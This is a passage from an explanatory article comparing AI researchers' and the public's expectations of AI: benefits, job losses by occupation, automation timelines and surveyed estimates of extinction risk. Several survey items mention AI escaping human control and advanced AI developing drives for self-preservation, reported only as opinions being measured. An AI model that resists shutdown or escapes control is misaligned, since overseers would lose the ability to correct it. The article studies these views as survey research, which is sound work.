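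These practitioners were far more pessimistic than UCL's researchers. A year earlier, only 9% of the UCL group had thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The later date and the recruitment might each explain some of the difference. The team recruited through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey responses. Most participants were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

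Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts and US adults how AI would affect different parts of life by 2040, and the experts were more pessimistic on most subjects. Among the experts, 70% expected more harm than good for wealth inequality, compared with 37% of the public. The figures were 79% and 66% for privacy, 67% and 51% for politics and elections, and 54% and 41% for basic human rights. The public was more pessimistic about jobs. The center describes its expert survey as a non-scientific canvassing, so its percentages describe only the experts who answered. Still, the results show that whether experts appear more optimistic than the public depends on which experts a survey includes.

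### Why researchers expect more benefit

Experts were also more positive than the public about earlier technologies. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2007 study of nanotechnology in which 375 laypeople saw higher risks than 46 experts did. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the public has rated other new technologies as riskier and less beneficial than scientists have. An explanation specific to AI is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap.

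**Personal stake.** Most researchers expect to gain from AI, which may be because they have built careers on it or because people who already believe in AI choose the field. None of these surveys can separate the two explanations. Questions about using other people's work to train AI models should be a good test, because strict rules would take up researchers' time and money. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train on public data without explicit consent, and the paper suggests that practitioners' pay and career prospects may influence their answers. UCL's results point the other way, with 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers choosing explicit permission from the creator, compared with 37% of the British public in another survey. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with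 5% of researchers, and without those answers about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the US. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. The large share of men therefore explains perhaps a sixth of the gap. Women in the expert sample were also more hopeful than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

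Women's doubts may partly concern whose interests AI serves. Three-quarters of Pew's experts said the people who design AI take men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% said the same about women's perspectives. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry.

Experts who work for companies trust companies more than academics do. In Pew's survey, 39% of private-sector experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of university experts, almost the same as among the public. But corporate employment cannot explain researchers' hopes for AI itself, because most of UCL's respondents worked outside companies and nearly all of them thought AI could do some good. Academics also have a stake in AI, since they depend on interest in it for grants and jobs.

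The evidence is mixed on whether the public is pessimistic only because it knows too little about AI, in which case people who know more should think like researchers. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and another in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more. Both results would make sense if knowledge made people more aware of both the risks and the benefits, the combination Bao and colleagues found most often among scientists. The YouGov polls fit the same pattern, with frequent users reporting both more fear of extinction and higher hopes for society. In Loakman and Lin's survey, members of the public who worked in technology did not differ significantly from the rest, although there were only about 60 of them.

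Public knowledge of AI is also uneven. In a survey of 3,513 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 61% had heard of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Roshni Modhvadia, who worked on the survey, told Communications of the ACM that people understand what AI might mean for society without knowing the technical details.

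Some public doubts are about the people who develop AI. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that a panel of US adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025 viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* adds that AI scientists scored lower on sharing the public's values (2.67 against 3.31 for climate scientists). It also reports that growing familiarity with AI between 2024 and 2025 did not make people more accepting. Teaching people how AI works would not settle doubts about its purposes and side effects.

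### Does distance lend enchantment?

O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the idea from the sociology of technology that "distance lends enchantment". According to this idea, the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one stage removed.

Researchers, who work closely with AI, expect much more good from it than the public does. In both the British and the American surveys, the public chose "don't know" more often than researchers did. About four in ten US adults had no view on whether AI designers take different groups' perspectives into account.

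The idea may fit better if the people one stage removed are company executives, investors and politicians. O'Donovan and colleagues object that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate public debate, but they did not survey such people as a separate group, so their data cannot show whether these people are more certain than researchers. The survey does show that researchers disagree with each other. For example, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. This does not necessarily mean they are uncertain, because people who disagree may each be sure of their own answer.

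The Aachen data support a different version of the claim, that distance from the technology may make AI seem more powerful without making it seem more useful. Members of the German public thought it more likely than experts did that within ten years AI would be conscious (−11 for the public against −52 for experts on the likelihood scale), know everything (−15 against −55) or escape human control (+18 against −24). Experts thought it more likely that AI would improve health (+69 for experts against +20 for the public) and help people with their tasks (+87 against +39). The 119 experts are too few and too heavily German to settle the point.

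### Different countries and different years

Pew's comparison is the most reliable because both of its surveys were done in the US at nearly the same time. UCL's is weaker because only about 400 of its researchers said they worked in the UK, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise against reading it too precisely. They also warn that researchers probably understand the terms more technically than the public does. In the Aachen study, the experts answered in English and the public in German.

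Survey dates matter more now that public opinion is changing. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly review of the field, still relied on Pew's 2024 surveys to compare experts with the public. Comparing newer public polls with those older expert figures would be misleading. The gap on whether AI will lead to fewer jobs, for example, was 25 points in 2024. Using the public's answers from June 2026 with the 2024 expert figure would widen it to 32 points, but the extra seven points would be real only if experts had not changed their minds since.

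## Do AI and robotics researchers expect the job losses the public fears?

Most AI experts do not expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs, although many expect it to shrink particular occupations. In Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys, 39% of AI experts and 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Among experts, 19% expected more jobs and a third expected little difference, compared with 5% and 14% of the public. More of the public were unsure, but the gap remains among people who gave a definite answer, with 77% of the public and 43% of experts expecting fewer jobs.

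The gap in worry was slightly wider, with 56% of the public and 25% of experts extremely or very concerned about job loss. In the same surveys, 73% of experts and 23% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, and 69% of experts and 21% of the public thought it would be good for the economy. One expert told Pew's interviewers that they were excited about the automation of code, even though much of their own job was software engineering.

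### Occupation by occupation

Pew also asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in particular occupations. The table combines Pew's report with two news stories about the results, from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) and NBC Miami.

| Share expecting fewer jobs over 20 years (2024) | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Factory workers | 60% | 67% |
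| Journalists | 60% | 59% |
| Software engineers | 50% | 48% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% |
| All jobs in the US | 39% | 64% |

Experts were much more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. Jeff Gottfried, Pew's associate director of research, told NBC Miami that experts see driving jobs as ready for disruption because driverless vehicles are improving. About a fifth of the public were unsure, but even among those with an opinion, only 42% expected fewer jobs. This may be partly because the public distrusts the vehicles. In the German study by Brauner and colleagues, the public thought self-driving cars much riskier than experts did, and people who doubt that driverless trucks are safe may also doubt that they will replace drivers.

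Experts were also more pessimistic about lawyers, while the public was more pessimistic about teachers, doctors and musicians. The two groups gave almost the same answers for cashiers, journalists and software engineers.

Experts were more likely to expect losses in each of the first five occupations in the table than in the economy as a whole. The public was more likely to expect losses overall than in any occupation except cashiers and factory workers. Experts and the public therefore disagree more about whether other jobs will replace the lost ones than about which jobs AI will take. Some experts share the public's doubt that the lost jobs will be replaced. One told Pew that AI was creating perhaps ten jobs for every thousand it took away, and expected truck drivers to be gone in 10 to 20 years.

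### The public as the less cautious forecaster

An older survey found a similar gap between experts and other people, and treated the public's expectations as a problem to manage. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017), an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, asked three groups, several hundred people in all, which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The occupations came from a well-known 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk. A small group of economists and machine-learning researchers had labelled the 70 occupations by hand, judging 37 to be at risk, and Frey and Osborne then used machine learning to classify 702 occupations based on those labels. Walsh wanted other people's judgements because the 47% estimate depended on the original labels.

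Walsh's AI experts had published at two leading AI conferences. His robotics experts had published at a leading robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society for robotics. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. All three groups answered between 20 January and 5 February 2017. Walsh also asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

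| Group | Answered on occupations | Occupations at risk (average, out of 70) | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 473 | 36.5 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Both groups of experts put fewer occupations at risk than the readers did, and the two expert groups did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between experts and readers was modest, since even the robotics experts thought about 41% of the occupations were at risk, compared with 52% for the readers. Experts and readers differed much more on dates. The experts' 50% dates were more than two decades later than the readers', and their 90% dates were about half a century later. In all three groups, people who expected capable machines sooner also tended to put more occupations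 at risk.

Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared, and that researchers should put more effort into managing public expectations of progress. He noted that AI funding had collapsed in past "winters", when progress fell short of expectations. He left open whether automation would reduce the total number of jobs, calling this an important question.

The readers did not represent the public well, because they were well educated and had chosen to click on an article about a poker program that had just beaten leading human players. The article also told them about Frey and Osborne's study before inviting them to take the survey, which may have encouraged them to see many jobs as at risk. Their median answer of 37 occupations was the same as the number in the original study.

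Walsh's advice turned out to be wrong about the speed of progress. He listed natural-language understanding among the fundamental problems still holding AI back, but language is now what AI systems handle best. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI models on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks drawn from the same US government database of occupations that Frey and Osborne used. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of the results. On tasks that take a person roughly an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

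If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. They count work of minimally sufficient quality as a success, but an employer may not accept it. The tasks also exclude physical work, so the study provides little evidence about manipulation, another of the problems on Walsh's list. Mertens and colleagues found that performance had risen steadily across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few of them. Workers might therefore see the change coming, but it would affect more occupations.

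Researchers' forecasts have moved too. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. That is only three years later than The Conversation's readers predicted in 2017, and for a more demanding milestone. Nobody yet knows whether the readers were right, but the researchers' forecast removes the main reason for telling the public to expect less.

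*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, describes the same change. After the AI winters, researchers learned to stress rigorous results and avoid predictions. Academics remain a bit more cautious than others, but the author says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do for a long time. Some researchers say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet they seem to live as they did before. This is one researcher's impression, not a survey result.

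### Two questions and a 56-year gap

The most-cited forecasts of automation come from the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts asks respondents when they expect two milestones to be reached, assuming that scientific progress continues without major disruption. It calls the first high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is full automation of labour, when every occupation is fully automatable.

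| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures for tasks and for the newest round come from Portfolio, and the earlier figures for occupations come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Taken literally, the answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Yet researchers expect all occupations to become automatable more than half a century after all tasks do. Individual respondents have not necessarily contradicted themselves, because only some of them answer each question. In 2023, for example, 774 of the 2,778 respondents answered the one about occupations.

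The gap has appeared in more than one survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the two questions as conceptually similar and noted that the occupations question had already produced strikingly later dates in 2016. According to Portfolio, the newest survey's team is still unsure why the difference is so large, but thinks the definitions and the way the questions are asked may contribute. Another possibility is that respondents think of what AI already does well when asked about "every task", but of the jobs that would be hardest to replace, such as nurse, judge or plumber, when asked about "every occupation".

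The choice between the two dates matters a great deal to workers, since someone who was 25 in 2024 would be 43 in 2042 and 99 in 2098. A journalist can make researchers sound alarmed about work by quoting only 2042, or relaxed by quoting only 2098.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests reporting a range instead. Its reanalysis combines the 2023 answers to both questions and gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The range summarizes researchers' views more accurately, but it is too wide to help anyone choose a career.

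Both questions are about what machines could do, not about employment. Employers may take years to adopt a technology that already works, or may never adopt it where customers insist on a person or the law requires one. Demand for new kinds of work could also grow as old work disappears. This may explain why Pew's experts gave moderate answers about jobs up to 2044, while researchers in a different survey a few months later gave even odds that machines would outperform people at everything by 2042. The later date for occupations is easier to reconcile with Pew's 39%, but neither date is a forecast of mass unemployment.

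### How high jobs rank among researchers' worries

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI, 7.1% gave answers about jobs. Jobs were the fourth most common category, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), and came up about twice as often as existential risk. One respondent feared massive unemployment because AI might, for the first time, replace office jobs entirely.

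Researchers in companies were slightly more likely than others to name jobs (9% against 7%). This may be because they know more about what employers plan to do with AI, or it may be chance, since fewer than a quarter of respondents worked outside universities and research organisations. The 7.1% counts only first choices, so it does not measure how many researchers expect job losses.

Specialists in AI risk do not rank job loss as their top concern either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts each chose from a list of 24 risks the three they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Job loss was not among the five most common choices. However, the experts' choices varied widely, and they considered a five-year period,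 compared with Pew's 20 years.

Some researchers nevertheless see unemployment as a serious danger to society. *Why They're Worried* (2023) collected the views of experts who had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. One of them, Samuel Tenka, argued that AI could displace people without coming anywhere near human cognition, because in many jobs it only had to be good enough. Another signatory feared that very high unemployment would leave a large part of the population with no stake in society's success. Others were more worried that people would lose skills as they handed more of their thinking to machines.

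### Forecasts since 2025

In 2017 Walsh's readers expected faster progress than the experts did, but the reverse now seems to be true. Portfolio reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

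Yet the public remains more worried about jobs, so its fear does not depend on a belief in rapid progress. Pew also found in 2024 that 74% of experts but just 17% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive over the next 20 years. Many experts expect AI to raise output without reducing employment, but many members of the public expect job losses with little increase in output. They therefore have little reason to believe that gains from AI will pay for new jobs.

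*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent of these surveys, compared US adults with Anthropic staff. More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. Among staff, 59% said that with AI, a well-suited task took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

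Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. Anthropic's staff may therefore expect more unemployment than the public does, the reverse of what Pew found among experts in 2024. The comparison is limited because Anthropic surveyed its own employees, not all of whom are researchers, and people who join an AI company probably believe in its products more than other people do. Their jobs may also be unusually easy to automate, because so much of the work is software.

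Economists have become somewhat more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the US economy. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that all three groups expected significant progress in AI and associated faster progress with lower employment. The economists gave a 47% chance of moderate progress by 2030, meaning systems that can run semi-autonomous laboratories and complete complex projects under supervision. They gave a 14% chance of rapid progress, in which AI does years of research in days and acts as independently as a chief executive.

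Economists forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 61.9%. The median economist expected the rate to fall by 1.6% over five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast was 59.3% by 2030, which would be the first rate below 60% in more than five decades. Part of the decline would come from an ageing population rather than AI. Participation can also miss job losses, because people who lose a job and look for another still count as part of the labour force.

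### The dispute over Amodei's warning

The public argument about jobs, led by company executives, has been much sharper than these surveys. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay. Amodei trained as a scientist and led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, but he now speaks as the head of a company that sells the technology.

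Jensen Huang said at a technology conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, and has not worked as an AI researcher. He expected AI to change every job, eliminating some and creating others, and suggested that Amodei was using fear to argue that only a few companies should build AI. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, also disputed the forecast and said his company had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level workers on that scale.

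Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Huang. He doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and he has argued that people should ask economists about employment, not computer scientists like himself. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with LeCun for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, takes the opposite view. He has predicted that companies will use AI to replace workers, causing massive unemployment.

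There are therefore both researchers and executives on each side of the dispute. Commercial interest does not settle it, because companies on both sides have something to gain. Warning about job losses helps Anthropic advertise how capable its models are, while reassurance suits Nvidia, whose sales would suffer if governments restricted AI.

The main disagreement is over how quickly employers will cut jobs as AI becomes more capable, and the researcher surveys described above barely address this. Anthropic's survey of its own staff supports Amodei's view of what AI may be able to do by 2030, but it cannot show how other companies will use AI. LeCun advises listening to economists, who do not fully support either side. They expect some effect, but a smaller one than Amodei does.

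### Employment so far

Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong. The evidence so far is mixed. In mid-2026 the US economy was still adding jobs strongly, despite the AI-related cuts at large companies. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, writes that many economists attribute rising graduate unemployment to high interest rates and suspect that some companies blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management. Chivers adds that the same economists are starting to take seriously the possibility that AI could soon disrupt the labour market.

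The clearest signs that AI is affecting employment are among the workers Amodei warned about. Economists at Stanford University have found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not that displacement is widespread. Young people could be affected first because AI can do many of the routine tasks that employers give to beginners. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic also hit some of the same occupations, particularly software development, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to AI.

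## How seriously do AI researchers take the risk of human extinction?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys see some chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable, but few call it their greatest worry. Writers on each side tend to quote only the finding that supports their view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for governments to halt the race towards AI far more capable than people, cites AI Impacts' survey as evidence of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a serious threat. Responsible AI UK calls the UCL survey, in which 3.4% of replies named existential risk, a clear corrective to media hype. Both quote their surveys accurately.

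### One chance in twenty, or one in ten

AI Impacts asks each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. One is general, one specifies human inability to control AI as the cause, and one is limited to the next 100 years. In a fourth question, AI Impacts asks everyone to assume that AI can already outperform people at every task, and then asks about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)".

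The table gives the median answers. Those up to 2023 come from AI Impacts and the newest from Portfolio.

| Round | Extremely bad outcomes | Extinction or disempowerment | Same, through inability to control AI | Same, within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 5% | 5% | 10% | not asked |
| 2023 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| December 2024 | not given | 10% | not given | not given |

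In 2022 and 2023, the question about losing control of AI produced a figure twice as high as the general question about extinction. It should have been no higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows how much the wording matters. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. YouGov saw a similar effect among Americans in 2023.

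Researchers' estimates also vary widely around the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three randomly assigned versions of the question gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

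The general median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably moved much less. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half answer 10% or higher.

Individual estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that most individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate because they vary so much, though she leaves open whether the group's combined judgement is any good.

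Researchers can take the risk seriously and still disagree about policy. In the December 2024 round, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But when AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

### Sixteenth out of fifty-one

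Of the 3,718 replies to UCL's survey, about 126 (3.4%) were on existential risk, which ranked sixteenth among the team's 51 categories. More respondents named hype (5.1%) or the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%). One respondent who worried about malicious use dismissed the rogue superintelligence of science fiction and was concerned instead about people using much "more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit".

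Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the replies, says in Responsible AI UK's account that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Five of the team's categories concern this subject.

| Category | Share of replies | Example of a reply, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People make high-stakes decisions with AI without knowing whether it serves their interests |
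| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over and humans die out |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI is the most interesting worry |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | AGI is coming and nobody is ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans lose power as AI systems become more capable |

These add up to 12.0%, which is the most the share could be, because the team could file one reply under up to three categories. If the categories overlapped completely, the share would be only 4.0%. Some of the replies are also not about extinction. For example, a researcher who distrusts AI in high-stakes decisions may be thinking of a hospital or a court.

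That ceiling may be too low, however, because the UCL team sorted replies mostly by the cause of harm, not its size. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a deadly virus would probably have been counted under "malicious use", although AI Impacts' general question also covers extinction caused that way.

The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the replies. Counted as a single category, the 12% would rank above malicious use (10.6%), the largest category in the list. But combining categories would also raise the share of other subjects. O'Donovan and colleagues find that nearly 25% of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worries about what people do with AI were at least twice as common as worries about AI escaping human control.

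### Why both findings can be true

If every researcher thought there was a 60% chance that AI would flood public life with false information and a 5% chance that it would cause human extinction, AI Impacts would report a median extinction risk of 5%. UCL would probably record their answers as "misinformation" and might report that nobody was most worried about extinction.

Somebody else with the same two probabilities might name extinction because it would be so much worse. Respondents to the UCL question decide for themselves how to weigh a harm's likelihood against its severity, how soon it might come and whether anyone can do anything about it.

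AI Impacts' own data support this explanation. It also asked respondents how concerned they were about specific scenarios over the next 30 years, and Portfolio reports the results for December 2024. Of the respondents, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about false information, such as deepfakes, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were this concerned about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and growing inequality. Fewer were this concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%) or AI causing a catastrophe (43%).

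The researchers whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 10% were much more likely to be concerned about misinformation than about losing control of AI, as were UCL's respondents. But 43% to 46% of them were seriously concerned about losing control, several times UCL's 12%. A question about researchers' single greatest worry misses many who have this concern.

Combining the two surveys gives a rough estimate that at least three-quarters of researchers who see at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment would name a different concern first. This assumes that the UCL and AI Impacts samples held similar opinions, and that everyone who named one of the five categories in the table would also have given extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. On those assumptions, 51% of researchers would give it at least that chance, and no more than 12% would name it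 first.

This is still odd, since few people would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Some researchers may not fully believe the probability they gave, or may expect the danger to come long after they die. Professional habit could also matter, since *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes academics who learned from the AI winters to avoid speculating about the future. Such researchers may never speculate about extinction unless a questionnaire asks for its probability.

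### Believing that AGI will come

Researchers who consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable are more likely to worry about extinction. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry and 2% named hype. Among those who disagreed, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype.

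The paper presents the 5% and 1% as covering existential risk and alignment together, but they fit existential risk alone better. Replies about either subject must make up at least 4.0% of the total. For that to be true, the respondents with no opinion on AGI would have had to name these subjects about as often as the believers did. To reach the 3.4% for existential risk alone, they would have needed a rate of only about 2.4%, which is between the rates of the other two groups.

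Believers in AGI were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Within that group, the people most worried about extinction may not be the ones most eager for speed. Believing that AGI is coming seems to make people see both greater risks and greater benefits.

Even among researchers who think AGI is inevitable, about 95% named something other than extinction. One reason may be that some of them don't expect AGI soon. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could hold that view and still expect AGI eventually, by a method that nobody has invented yet.

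### Does asking for a number create the worry?

O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk, and object that its questions don't let respondents frame risk in any other way. People asked for a probability of extinction will give one even if they had never thought about the subject, so the question may produce some of the concern it is meant to measure.

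Grace defended the survey on AI Impacts' blog on 31 October 2025. She pointed out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. Her team also had people take the survey while thinking aloud, to check that they understood the questions as intended.

About 5% of those who began the 2023 survey did not finish it, and about 5% of those who finished skipped the final question on extinction. She also considers the worst case, in which all of these people were the least worried in the sample. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

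Her other evidence is about who replied. In 2022 she sent invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. The response rate did not differ systematically between them, although she says this was not a careful experiment. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely as average to reply and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have pulled the median down.

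These arguments deal fairly well with the suspicion that alarmed researchers were overrepresented in the survey. A comparison with people who chose to attend an event on the subject also helps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the general question, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, far above the 5% in AI Impacts' survey. The Harvard question differed slightly in wording and format and was asked more than two years later, but these differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

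Grace's defence is weaker against the charge that the question itself produces the number. Her best evidence that committed worriers did not drive the result is the 5% median among people who had given the subject little or no thought. But the same median would be likely if people chose 5% as a convenient way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

However, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If 5% were only a reflex answer, some of them should have settled on a much smaller number, which would have lowered their median. This evidence is not conclusive either, because people who already suspect a danger are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

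Grace's last argument is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that speeds up or regulates a technology is already relying on a guess about how it will turn out, and she would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to ask researchers, but it doesn't justify treating 5% or 10% as a measurement, and she recommends more dedicated analysis over acting on the exact numbers.

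UCL's question also influences the answers, because it asks for only one worry. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the replies that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a term that computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use for a powerful tool that spreads gradually and stays under human control. The replies show that most researchers worry first about how people use AI, but not that they expect AI to stay an ordinary tool. Half of the same respondents thought AGI was inevitable.

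### Two camps

Neither of these surveys asked researchers why they did or did not worry about extinction. In a study published in January 2025, Field tried to find out by testing researchers' reactions to common arguments about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and roughly a tenth were safety researchers.

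Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
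| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

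Field grouped the researchers into two camps based on which of these answers tended to go together. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate the risks, and they want AGI sooner. The other camp sees advanced AI as an agent that people may be unable to control. Its members expect such AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they want more caution.

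The camps describe beliefs that tend to occur together, and Field does not report how many people belong to each. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, on a scale where 1 means they always rise together, so many respondents must have held a mixture. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

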